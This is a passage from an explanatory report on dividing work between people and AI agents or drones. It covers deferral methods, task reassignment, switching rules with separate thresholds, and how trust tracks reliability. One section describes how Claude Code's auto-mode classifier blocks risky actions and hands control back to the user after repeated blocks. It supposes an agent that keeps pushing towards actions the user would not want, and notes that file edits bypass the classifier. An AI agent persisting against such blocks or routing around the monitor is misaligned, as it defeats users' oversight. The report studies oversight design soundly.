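An agent with a low average error rate may still be the wrong choice for some cases. Suppose that 10 of every 100 contacts are distant vehicles, and that the healthy drone misclassifies 11% of these but only 1% of the rest. Its average error rate is still 2%. If a person takes the distant vehicles and errs on 4% of them, the expected cost of 100 contacts falls from 200 units to 160. The saving disappears if the person errs on 8%, which is quite possible because vehicles that are hard to classify by camera may be hard for people too.

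*Learning to defer* is a way of training software to make this choice case by case. The system consists of a classifier, which picks a label, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that label or pass the case to a person. For a given case *x*, the ideal rejector passes it on if

P(person is right | *x*) ≥ P(classifier's best label is right | *x*)

Learning to defer assigns each case separately to the model or the person, without accounting for the person's time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard method, in which one network has an output for each label and an extra one for "defer". Training raises the score of the correct label on every example, and also raises the "defer" score on examples that the person labelled correctly. The network learns where the person tends to be right from past answers alone, and normally treats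 the person's accuracy as fixed.

People's accuracy changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system also tracks whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested it on image labelling, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the new system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for standard learning to defer. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points.

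Most of this gain came from learning when the annotator usually tires. When the researchers withheld all feedback about recent answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when an annotator's accuracy dropped at a time not covered in training, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points. The system also improved results on chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts were simulated there too, and for the X-rays the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, predicting a person's accuracy from how much work they have already done, and its method also outperformed standard ones.

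These systems could help with a tired commander, but they assume that the classifier's task stays the same. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) provide evidence relevant to a degrading drone in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* They trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in a set of about 101,000 retinal photographs, and then blurred the test images or added noise. Two learned-deferral methods performed badly. On noisy images, one mostly handed over cases it had classified correctly and kept those it had got wrong.

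Some methods that were not trained to defer held up better. They estimate uncertainty directly, for example by sampling several versions of the network and measuring how much their answers differ, and hand over the most uncertain cases. But when Wundram and Baumgartner used photographs from a different type of camera, none of the networks classified well enough for it to matter which cases were handed over.

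At that point it may be sensible to hand everything to the expert. Yu and colleagues included a fallback for this, which measures how far new data lie from the training data and assumes a 50% risk of error beyond a set distance. It flagged every case at ten other river stations. Handing everything to the expert had the lowest cost at eight of the ten, but only if the expert was always right and had unlimited time. The fallback also depends on a visible change in the data, so it would miss a new type of vehicle that looks much like a familiar one.

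### Learning about the party that is not working

Allocation also affects what the team can learn. If the commander takes over every contact, the drone produces no new results, so the team cannot tell that rain has washed its lens clean. Mou and colleagues point out that, conversely, a system that rarely defers to a tired person cannot detect when that person has recovered. They suggest deferring occasionally to check.

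Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, built such exploration into a method for choosing among experts whose availability and accuracy can change. The system learns only whether the party it chose was right, so on a small share of cases it chooses at random. They proved, under certain assumptions, that its average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. The proven limit on the gap between them shrinks slowly, by a factor of ten for every thousandfold increase in cases.

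In the drone example, exploring by sending one contact in 20 to the degraded drone would increase the average loss by only 0.15 units per contact. But Dang and colleagues' method also sometimes picks a label at random, which nobody would accept for a vehicle approaching a military base. A team could safely randomise only the choice between the drone and the person.

### Allowing for the person's workload

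A person who takes over more contacts has less time for each. Suppose the commander errs on 4% of contacts when handling 10 in an hour but on 8% when handling 20, and that 20 arrive while the drone is degraded. The expected loss is 200 units if the drone handles them all, 220 if the commander does, and 170 if they split them equally. The equal split is the best of the three, but comparing two fixed error rates would never lead to it.

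*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) shows how to find the best split of tasks between a person and software. Each task has a referral index, which is the expected cost if the software decides minus the expected cost if the person decides while handling *w* tasks in total. For a given *w*, the software should refer the *w* tasks with the highest indices to the person. It repeats the calculation for every feasible *w* and chooses the one that reduces the expected cost most.

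They tested this with volunteers who labelled objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile, a task much like the drone's. The volunteers followed a decision tree that, when applied without mistakes, catches 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 4.6% of the others. The software's simpler tree catches 81% and wrongly flags 18%. In the first experiment, volunteers had two minutes to label 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and the system assigned random labels to any they hadn't finished.

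The results roughly matched a simple model in which a person needs 12 seconds per object and so completes ten in a round. Under that model, a person with 15 objects would catch about 75% of hostile ones and wrongly flag about 20% of the others, which is worse than the software on both counts. The decline reflects unfinished work more than poorer judgement, so handling unfinished objects differently would change the curve. Kaza and colleagues also excluded 10 of the 28 participants, mostly or entirely for finishing less than 55% of their tasks, which probably makes people look better under load than they are.

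In the second experiment, 14 other volunteers worked under two policies. One referred the tasks with the highest indices, and the other referred seven random tasks per round. The index policy produced significantly lower costs, although random referral is a weak baseline. In simulations, a policy that chose tasks by their indices but referred the same number each round did almost as well as the full method. So choosing the right tasks mattered more than adjusting the load from one round to the next, at least when the best load varied little.

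*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers language models that can pass questions to overloaded human experts. The system has to learn the model's accuracy from the experts' feedback, which arrives late and covers only some cases.

### Letting team members reassign tasks

All these methods rely on a central calculation, but team members can also negotiate among themselves. Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022) at TNO tested a protocol for this, which they call proactive task reassignment, in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*. A team member who encounters a task considers whether delegating it would benefit the team and, if so, chooses a recipient and sends a request. The recipient considers whether accepting would benefit the team, then replies. If the recipient accepts, the sender removes the task from its list. Otherwise the sender keeps it for the time being.

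The researchers tried the protocol in a simulated search of a damaged ship, where agents find and repair faults along set routes. An agent asks for help when it estimates that a teammate's skill exceeds its own by more than a threshold. The recipient then goes through these conditions in order:

1. It accepts if it has no tasks left.
2. It declines if the sender is more skilled at the task.
3. It declines if the task is too far away.
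4. It declines if its own list is longer than the sender's by more than a threshold.
5. Otherwise it accepts.

An idle agent thus accepts even jobs it is bad at. That does little harm on the ship, where low skill only slows repairs. In a second simulation, of urban search and rescue, some agents could not do certain jobs at all, so an idle agent accepted a job only if it had some skill at it.

In a pilot without people, teams of five agents each completed 100 searches at two levels of difficulty. One agent in each team was moderately good at every type of repair, and the other four each specialised in one type. The agents knew exactly how skilled their teammates were.

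| Team | Average completion time, easy | Average completion time, difficult | Tasks exchanged, easy and difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchanges | 2,742 | 3,453 | None |
| Exchanges based on skill | 1,468 | 1,982 | 28.5% and 24.7% |
| Exchanges based on skill, distance and workload | 1,596 | 2,289 | 25.4% and 19.9% |

Exchanging tasks by skill alone cut the time by 46% in the easy searches and 43% in the difficult ones. The researchers had expected agents that also considered distance and workload to be fastest, but these agents were slower, possibly because the thresholds were badly chosen. Accounting for workload crudely can be worse than ignoring it, even though the radar experiment suggests that workload matters.

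Schadd and colleagues then had people work with two agents in both simulations. They recruited 44 participants and excluded eight because of technical problems. Each participant did one simulation with agents that explained their requests and replies, and the other with agents that did not. Afterwards, participants predicted how the agents would respond in new situations. Their scores averaged 0.74 with explanations and 0.59 without. Participants were no better with explanations than without at saying which agent suited which task.

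Explanations improved people's mental models of the agents in this one respect but did not improve team performance. The evidence on performance is thin because the results reported for it are participants' ratings, not completion times. Explanations did not change how smoothly people felt the collaboration went. The findings on mental effort are inconsistent because the text describes the effect of explanations as not significant, while the statistical table gives a *p*-value of 0.012.

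Neither study varied an agent's skill during the work. If a drone degrades but still assumes its usual 2% error rate, it would not ask the commander for help. The protocol can only be as good as the skill estimates it uses, so somebody has to keep them up to date.

### Reassignment in large networks of agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a broader framework in which people and agents delegate to one another, possibly through long chains. Before assigning a task, the delegator breaks it into parts whose results somebody can verify. People and agents then bid for the parts, and a contract sets out the monitoring, the limits of the agent's authority and a backup if needed. The delegator skips this process for very small, routine tasks, because arranging the delegation would take more effort than it is worth.

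The delegator keeps comparing the current arrangement with the alternatives during the work. It may reassign a task because the agent's performance has declined, a result has failed a check, the agent has stopped responding or a more urgent task has arrived. The response depends mainly on whether the team can undo the damage. The system can automatically reassign a reversible task, but if a critical, irreversible task fails, it should stop the work or bring in a person. For the drone, the team can correct a wrong label on a screen until somebody acts on it.

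Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs. This can happen unintentionally too. A drone that has spent a week classifying nearby vehicles in sunshine will have an excellent record, but that record is of little use in deciding whether it should classify distant ones at dusk.

Frequent reassignment can also leave a task bouncing between two barely qualified agents. To prevent this, the framework includes waiting periods before a task can be reassigned again and rising fees for repeated transfers. The framework is a proposal without experiments, and it does not specify how long the waiting periods should be or how far performance has to fall before a task is reassigned.

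## Rules for switching between modes

Changing the mode alters how the team handles every contact until somebody changes it back, whereas reassigning a task only settles who handles one contact. If a vehicle is half hidden behind a wall, the drone can pass that contact to the commander and carry on. If mud covers the drone's lens, passing on single contacts would help little, because the drone cannot identify which of its answers are wrong. The team then has to change mode so that the commander checks the drone's work in general.

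The two decisions also need different evidence. To reassign a contact, the team compares the expected cost of each party handling it. To change the mode, the team needs signs that the agent's reliability or grasp of the plan has changed, which usually build up over many tasks. A *switching rule* states the condition for moving from one mode to another. Without one, the switch depends on somebody noticing the problem and deciding to act.

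### The modes as states

The four modes can serve as the states of a diagram, with arrows for the plausible moves between them.

```
parallel performance <---> management by exception <---> training
         ^                            ^                      ^
         |                            v                      |
         +----------------------> tasking <------------------+
```

There is no direct switch between parallel performance and training in either direction. When an agent starts to fail while nobody is standing by, someone has to find out whether training would help before training it. A newly trained drone should work for a while with a person on call before it works without help.

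Van Diggelen and colleagues want teams to be able to shift between the four relationships, but they don't specify what should trigger a shift. The only movement they describe is within management by exception, where the agent returns to working alone once the team has dealt with a problem. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, describe two moves that roughly match arrows in the diagram. Their simulated robots normally choose their own search areas, but a robot sweeps a particular area when its supervisor assigns one, then returns to choosing for itself. The other eight moves in the table are inferences from the definitions of the modes.

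| Move | Trigger | Who may start it | What changes for the person | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel performance to management by exception | An alarm about the error rate, or conditions known to cause errors, such as fog | Person, agent or monitoring software | Has to stay available and look out for breakdowns | Inferred |
| Management by exception to parallel performance | A long run of good results and few requests for help | Person | Only coordinates | Inferred |
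| Management by exception to training | Errors on something the agent can learn | Person | Checks constantly and gives feedback | Inferred |
| Training to management by exception | The agent reaches a set standard on checked work | Person | Stops correcting every result but stays on call | Inferred |
| Parallel performance to tasking | The person gives a direct order | Person | Chooses the agent's next task | Described by Hardin and Goodrich |
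| Tasking to parallel performance | The agent finishes the ordered task | Agent | Stops choosing tasks | Described by Hardin and Goodrich |
| Management by exception to tasking | The mission changes and the agent does not know the new plan | Person or agent | Chooses every task | Inferred |
| Tasking to management by exception | The agent has the new plan and proposes sensible tasks | Person | Answers requests for help | Inferred |
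| Training to tasking | The agent has learned the task but not the team's goal | Person | Stops correcting but still assigns work | Inferred |
| Tasking to training | The agent fails at tasks it receives | Person | Corrects the work as well as assigning it | Inferred |

In this scheme the agent or its monitoring software may call for closer supervision, but only the person may relax it. Agents tend to overestimate their own performance, so a degraded drone that could restore its own independence might do so too early. An unnecessary call for supervision does less harm, at 1 unit for each result the commander checks. As an exception, the robots may return to independent work by themselves after an order, because the order was unrelated to their reliability.

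### Who may make the switch

Hardin and Goodrich distinguish three arrangements by who can change how independently an agent works: only the supervisor (*adjustable* autonomy), only the agent (*adaptive* autonomy), or either (*mixed-initiative* control). Adjustable autonomy fails if the supervisor is not paying attention when the agent degrades, and adaptive autonomy fails if the agent cannot detect its own problem. Mixed-initiative control lets either party respond to the problem, but they may also undo each other's decisions.

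To compare the three, Hardin and Goodrich had people supervise 200 simulated robots searching a wilderness for five missing people. Ten belongings lay around each missing person as clues, among hundreds of irrelevant objects, and the supervisor judged whether each object the robots found was relevant. In the adaptive version, supervisors only made these judgments, and when they confirmed that an object belonged to a missing person, some robots began a closer search around it. In the adjustable version, supervisors also created search areas, assigned robots to them and set the robots' level of independence. The mixed version gave supervisors the same controls and also let the robots act on their own initiative.

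In the first experiment, 12 people each completed four ten-minute searches, with either 200 or 400 irrelevant objects. The arrangement made no significant difference to how many missing people the participants found. In the second experiment, with 18 people, the researchers slowed the robots and halved their chance of detecting an object. Participants found significantly fewer missing people under adaptive control than under the other two arrangements, which tied. The robots covered almost 90% of the ground under adaptive control, compared with 63% under mixed control and less than 55% under adjustable control, but they spent too little effort on the places where missing people were most likely to be.

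Mixed-initiative control had the highest calculated probability of success, at about 57%. Its main advantage over adjustable control was that it demanded less of the supervisor. Under adjustable control, robots stood idle 18% of the time waiting for instructions, and finds waited an average of 923 simulator steps for a judgement, compared with 550 under mixed-initiative control and 163 when supervisors had no robots to manage.

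Hardin and Goodrich acknowledge that slower robots with weaker sensors made human direction more important, so the second experiment favoured the arrangements that allowed such direction. The robots' reliability also stayed constant within each search, and a discovery or an order triggered each switch, never a failure. The results therefore support shared control of a large search team more directly than shared control of a drone that may degrade. The researchers limit the benefit to cases where people and agents have complementary abilities, agents can make progress without waiting for a person, and the interface lets one person direct many agents quickly.

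### Agents that work out when to ask for help

An agent that can ask for help needs a way to tell when help is worth having. In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006), Sellner, Heger and colleagues had three robots build a square frame from beams and connectors. One robot inserted the beams, another braced the connectors, and the third supplied the camera view. *Sliding autonomy* is their term for moving control back and forth between people and robots during the work.

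Most tasks had two parts, performing an action and monitoring it, and a person or the robots could do either. For example, the robots were good at pushing a beam into a connector, but their camera data was sometimes too noisy to show whether the beam had gone in. A person could judge that from the video while the robot kept pushing.

Before each task, and again after each failed attempt, the system estimates how long the task will take if the robots make the next attempt and how long if the person does. It chooses the shorter. For the robots, the estimate is:

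expected time = P(success) × time to succeed + P(failure) × (time to fail + expected time of the best next attempt)

The estimate for the person has the same form, and both estimates use records of earlier attempts, including those by the operator on duty. Suppose a person always succeeds in 9 minutes, while the robots succeed 75% of the time, taking 5 minutes when they succeed and 8 when they fail. If the robots try first and the person takes over after a failure, the expected time is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × (8 + 9) = 8 minutes. This is less than the person's 9 minutes, so the robots should start. Sellner and colleagues found that one failure tends to predict another. If the robots' chance of success falls to 40% after a failure, the expected time for a second attempt rises to 12.2 minutes, and the system should ask the person instead.

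The system also needed a way to take tasks back, because people rarely gave up control voluntarily. It treated an attempt that ran well beyond the usual time as a failure and then reconsidered who should go next. If an operator tried to return a task, the system would normally assign it straight back, because its estimates had hardly changed. It did not track the operator's workload, so it might ask for help with several tasks at once.

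Sellner and colleagues compared four ways of dividing the work between robots and an operator. Two members of the project team served as operators because the newcomers they had wanted to use were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training. The robots assembled a side of the frame alone 24 times. Each operator then completed 12 trials by remote control, 16 in which they helped only when the robots asked, and 20 under a mixed arrangement in which they could also step in unasked.

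The robots alone succeeded 75% of the time, and remote control succeeded 96% of the time. But successful runs by remote control took an average of 729 seconds for one operator and 911 for the other, compared with 437 to 492 seconds in the arrangements that used the robots' autonomy. The two shared arrangements were about as fast as the robots alone and generally more successful, and the mixed one succeeded more often than the one in which operators helped only on request. When one operator helped only on request, the success rate was no better than the robots' 75%. Robots can ask for help only with failures they detect, and Sellner and colleagues recommend the mixed arrangement whenever robots miss most of their own failures, as a drone with mud on its lens would.

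The study can't separate the effect of letting operators step in from the effect of the attention that makes stepping in useful. Operators watched the robots constantly under the mixed arrangement, but worked on something else with their screens off when only the robots could start a switch.

### Degraded robots and distracted operators

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a test of switching when either the operator or the robot might be impaired. Participants took a simulated robot through an arena and back, either steering it by hand or letting it drive itself to a point they chose. In one area, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made it worse at driving itself. In another, they distracted the participant with ten puzzles about rotated shapes.

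The switching software compares the robot's speed with the speed that an ideal planner would achieve on the same map. It smooths the shortfall so that a momentary dip does not count for much:

smoothed shortfall = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × previous smoothed shortfall

In the first version, control passed to the other party whenever the smoothed shortfall exceeded 0.07 metres per second. The researchers chose the settings by replaying earlier trials and finding those that best reproduced people's own decisions to switch. They abandoned this version after a small pilot showed that it still switched far too often. The second version graded the shortfall as small, medium or large, with overlaps between the grades. It switched only if the shortfall was large and the robot was not reversing, since reversing is probably an attempt to get out of trouble.

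Sixteen people used this version in two arrangements, one in which only the software could switch modes and one in which either the software or the operator could. Chiou and colleagues compared the results with the same people's earlier trials, in which only the operator could switch.

| Average per trial | Only the operator switches | Only the software switches | Either may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
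| Time to complete the course | 418.5 seconds | 392.3 seconds | 374.2 seconds |
| Time to complete a set of puzzles | 40.0 seconds | 33.2 seconds | 34.5 seconds |
| Workload reported by the operator | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Number of switches | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

People took 34 seconds on the puzzles when they had no robot to look after, so driving no longer slowed them down when the software helped. Collisions did not differ significantly between the arrangements. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement over operator-only switching may come from practice, because every participant had done the operator-only trials first, seven months earlier.

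The other two arrangements can be compared more fairly because the researchers varied their order. Letting the operator switch too saved 18 seconds but slightly raised the reported workload. In that arrangement, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches and served mainly as a backup. The operators switched about as often as they did without it, partly out of personal habit.

A later experiment with a physical robot in a realistic environment confirmed that operators who can switch modes outperform those limited to remote control. It also showed that, under mixed-initiative control, the software took too little account of the situation and sometimes conflicted with the operator over who had control.

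### Why restoring independence needs its own threshold

The abandoned Birmingham software used one threshold for switching in both directions. A single threshold causes needless switching when performance hovers near it. Suppose the commander takes over classification when the drone's last 50 results include four or more errors, and gives it back when they include three or fewer. The team keeps scoring the drone's answers while the commander classifies. If the drone's true error rate is 7%, the rate at which neither the drone nor the commander is the better choice overall, the team would switch about once every 34 contacts by chance alone. At 30 units per transfer, that wastes almost 0.9 units per contact. Setting the error threshold for restoring independence well below the one for withdrawing it leaves a gap in which the team keeps its current division of work. This is called *hysteresis*,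 and household thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

A second reason is that errors are more informative than correct results. In the cumulative-sum test described earlier, it takes about 19 correct results to offset a single error. Three errors close together can raise the alarm, but equally strong evidence that the drone has recovered would take 47 correct results in a row.

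A healthy drone would need an average of 79 contacts to produce the required run of 47, and having a person do the work in the meantime would cost almost 400 extra units. If the team accepted a run of 20, a healthy drone would qualify after about 25 contacts on average, but a degraded one would also qualify after about 72. The team can safely accept a shorter run if it knows the cause of the problem and has removed it, for example by wiping the lens.

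### A complete set of rules from manufacturing

Factory inspectors have used separate thresholds for decades. The manufacturing standard ISO 2859-1 sets how closely a buyer should inspect successive batches from a supplier. The buyer checks a random sample from each batch and accepts or refuses the whole batch. Inspection starts at the normal level and can switch to tightened or reduced. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the conditions for each switch.

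| Switch | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail within five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Tightened to no further inspection | Five batches fail during tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | A running score of good results reaches at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails |

A supplier moves from normal to tightened inspection after two failures and returns to normal after five successes in a row. A supplier on reduced inspection loses it after a single failure. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition, makes the move to tightened inspection automatic but lets the responsible authority decide whether to allow reduced inspection. It also adds a still lighter level, at which inspectors skip randomly chosen batches.

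The team could apply this idea to the drone by treating every 20 checked contacts as a batch that passes with no more than one error. A healthy drone would pass 94% of batches and a degraded one 39%. The rule of two failures in five would catch a degraded drone after an average of about 67 contacts and raise a false alarm about once every 1,860 contacts. The cumulative-sum test with a threshold of 4 would take only 43 contacts, with a similar rate of false alarms, but a commander can apply the batch rule with pencil and paper. After an alarm, a healthy drone would have a 73% chance of passing the next five batches, and a degraded one less than 1%. The standard's test is stricter at this stage because tightened inspection makes each batch harder to pass.

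The modes correspond only loosely to the inspection levels. Reduced inspection resembles parallel performance with occasional checks, tightened inspection resembles close supervision, and ending inspection resembles giving the task to a person. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), the previous edition of the standard, aims to make suppliers improve through the "economic and psychological pressure" of refused batches. That purpose does not carry over, because such pressure would have no effect on a muddy lens. An inspector can also refuse a bad batch before anyone uses it, while the base may act on a wrong classification within seconds.

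The standard also requires inspectors to apply the rules separately to each producer and each process, just as the team should score each drone separately.

### Writing a rule down as a work agreement

A switching rule needs a form that both the person and the agent can use. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose *work agreements*, in which one party (the debtor) owes the other (the creditor) some action or restraint if a stated condition comes true. An agreement can create an obligation, such as notifying a person about a possible hostile target, or a prohibition, such as a ban on flying over a village.

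Suppose the drone should need approval for its classifications once its cumulative score reaches 4. As a work agreement with the drone as debtor and the commander as creditor, the rule would go through these stages:

1. The commander proposes the agreement, stating the condition, the obligation and a deadline.
2. The drone accepts, or rejects the proposal and remains unrestricted. Acceptance limits its autonomy only if the condition comes true.
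3. The score reaches 4, which meets the condition.
4. The drone now has an obligation to send each classification to the commander before acting on it.
5. The drone satisfies the agreement if it does so by the deadline and violates it otherwise.
6. Either party may cancel the agreement, unless a higher rule prevents this.

A second agreement, with a stricter condition, would let the drone act independently again. The commander could read both thresholds in advance instead of guessing what the drone would do.

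The right to refuse or cancel makes sense when a drone has information the commander lacks, such as that its battery is too low to carry out an order, but it makes less sense for a safety rule that should take effect when the drone's judgement is poor. Van Diggelen and colleagues also describe *policies*, which apply to a whole group of agents as laws do, and a fallback rule should probably be one of these.

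The agreement also has to connect to the drone's software, through what Van Diggelen and colleagues call a *semantic anchor*. In their simplest example, a ban on left turns sets a program variable that the robot checks before turning. They leave open how to anchor agreements in neural networks, where no single variable stands for "left turn". The approval rule avoids much of this difficulty because the surrounding software can hold back a classification without changing how the network produces it. Someone still has to check enough results to supply the score.

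### The fallback rule in Claude Code

The coding agent Claude Code switches modes at published thresholds that users cannot change. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model, a classifier, reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent goes back to asking the user. Users can also switch modes themselves at any time, so the arrangement is mixed-initiative.

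One blocked action does not change the mode. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the two limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user would not want. In a test on 10,000 internal actions, an early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If such mistakes were independent, 20 of them would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions, and three in a row would almost never happen. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest a lasting cause. The agent may be persisting with a bad idea, or the classifier may lack information, such as which servers belong to the user's company.

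Switching back is much easier than in ISO 2859-1, because auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action. This is reasonable if the classifier lacked information that the user has. But approval is weak evidence that a misbehaving agent has stopped misbehaving, especially as users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The session total resets to zero only when the limit of 20 has triggered a fallback.

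A switching rule that hands control to a person needs another fallback for when no one is available. A drone, for example, might return to base. Claude Code may have no one to hand control to when it runs unattended. Anthropic originally ended such runs at the limit, but now the agent keeps working without taking the blocked action.

The rule also responds only to actions that the classifier blocks, so it does not detect poor work. Most edits to files in the user's own project skip the classifier, and an agent could introduce many mistakes through them without getting closer to either limit. The decline in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026 involved poor work rather than blocked actions, so counting blocked actions would probably not have revealed it.

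## How human trust follows an agent's reliability

Users of Claude Code can change its mode at any time, and a base commander could do the same with a drone. When a person chooses the mode, the choice depends on their *trust*, meaning how well they expect the agent to perform. Trust may differ from the agent's reliability, and it may take time to adjust when reliability changes.

### Trust that is too high or too low

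Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Trust encourages reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator who trusts a machine may still work by hand because switching it on takes too much effort. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. *Over-trust* is trust that exceeds the machine's reliability, and *under-trust*, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it.

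Trusting automation too much or too little has caused problems. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

In the drone example, a commander who still expects a 2% error rate from a drone that now errs 10% of the time leaves it alone, and loses 3 units per contact compared with taking over. A commander who expects 10% from a healthy drone takes over needlessly and loses 5. Under-trust therefore loses more here, but over-trust loses more when errors are serious enough. If each error meant a loss of 1,000 units, over-trust would lose 57 units per contact and under-trust 23. A wrong expectation causes no loss if it doesn't change the decision. In the original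 example, a commander who expects 5% from a healthy drone still leaves it at work, because the boundary for taking over is 7%.

Lee and See add two more ways trust can fail to match a machine's capability. Trust has poor *resolution* if it barely changes when the machine's capability changes a lot. It lacks *specificity* if a person trusts or distrusts the whole machine instead of its separate functions, as when a commander believes a drone's classifications because it flies well.

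### Trust against self-confidence

Much of what researchers know about trust over time goes back to experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice, and could control it by hand or leave it to the automation. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023), they rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. A pump failed during a single trial on one day and during every trial on another.

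Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial like this:

trust = φ₁ × previous trust + A₁ × (performance + φ₂ × previous performance) + A₂ × (fault + φ₃ × previous fault) + noise

Performance is the plant's output divided by its input. A₁ and A₂ weight performance and faults, and φ₂ and φ₃ account for the previous trial. The lag comes mainly from φ₁, the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. Suppose φ₁ is 0.5, φ₃ is zero and a fault lowers trust by 2 points. If the fault then disappears, trust is still 1 point lower after the next trial and half a point lower after the following one.

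Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model does not explain why these influences should be added together, and that it needs measures of performance and faults specific to this plant. The model also treats all faults alike, but operators judge automation more harshly when it fails at easy tasks, according to the same review. A drone that mistakes a lorry at the gate for a car may therefore lose more trust than one that misjudges a distant vehicle, even if both have the same error rate.

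Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, report that Lee and Moray's operators chose between automatic and manual control of the plant according to the difference between their trust in the automation and their self-confidence. The choice also depended on which form of control they had been using and on personal bias. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, likewise concludes that when people can choose whether to use automation, trust and self-confidence matter more than the automation's accuracy or the difficulty of the task.

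This comparison is similar to the rule for deciding who should do a task, but it uses beliefs instead of measured error rates. A commander takes over too readily if they are overconfident, or if they compare only accuracy and ignore the cost of labour.

Gao and Lee turned these findings into a model of when an operator switches:

trust = (1 − *s*) × previous trust + *s* × believed capability of the automation + noise

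preference = trust − self-confidence

Self-confidence follows the same equation as trust, but its input is how capable the operator believes they are at manual control. The operator switches to manual control when preference falls below −θ and back to automatic control when it rises above θ. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode. People therefore have some hysteresis even without a written switching rule.

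Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who had controlled a similar plant while faults affected either the automation or manual control. Participants tended to spend an entire four-minute trial in one mode. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much they used the automation. With θ at zero, the model switched modes constantly and accounted for only 6%. But Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit these same data, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

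Applying a model of this kind to the drone shows roughly how much is lost to the lag. Suppose the error rate the commander expects from the drone moves halfway towards the true rate every ten contacts. The commander takes over when the expected rate passes 8.5% and hands back control when it falls below 5.5%. After the drone degrades from 2% to 10%, the expected rate rises to 6%, 8% and then 9%, so the commander takes over after 30 contacts and has lost 90 units. If the expected rate has reached 10% by the time somebody wipes the lens, it falls to 6% and then 4%. The commander therefore hands back control 20 contacts after the drone has recovered, which loses 100 units.

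A real commander cannot see the drone's true error rate. A commander who took the share of errors in each ten contacts as the true rate would, by chance, take over from a healthy drone about once every 500 contacts, compared with once every 1,770 for the cumulative-sum test. Changing trust more slowly would prevent some of these false alarms but lengthen the delay in responding to a real fault. People may not manage this trade-off well. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study, found that people's observations of a robot's changing reliability differed from what would be expected from the probabilities.

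Gao and Lee also distinguish automation that operators can observe at any time from automation whose capability they can observe only while using it. An air traffic controller can watch how a radar performs without accepting its information, but has to use a photocopier's sorting function to see how well it works. In their model, the operator's belief about the second kind drifts back towards its starting point when the automation is not in use. A commander who had first thought highly of the drone might then put it back to work while its lens is still muddy. The plant data barely tested this part of the model, but the possible drift is another reason to let the drone keep classifying in the background and to show the commander the results.

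### When the failure comes early or late

*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) tested people under more pressure than in the pasteurisation plant, where participants often had several minutes to consider a fault. Participants drove a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task, which gave them enough work that they needed the robot's autonomy. They could let it drive itself or share control with it. Its reliability when driving itself dropped at set places near the beginning, in the middle or near the end of a run, and the order of these conditions varied between participants. After each wrong turn, a recorded voice announced the total so far and the penalty.

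The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they changed mode, and how well they thought they had performed. Yet when Desai and colleagues statistically analyzed many possible influences, they found that participants tied trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. If the same holds for the commander, performing badly at the controls could change the commander's trust in a drone even if the drone's reliability stayed the same.

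Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (2012), reanalysed the mode switches in the three conditions with a drop.

| When reliability dropped | Mode switches | Switches prompted by a warning |
|---|---|---|
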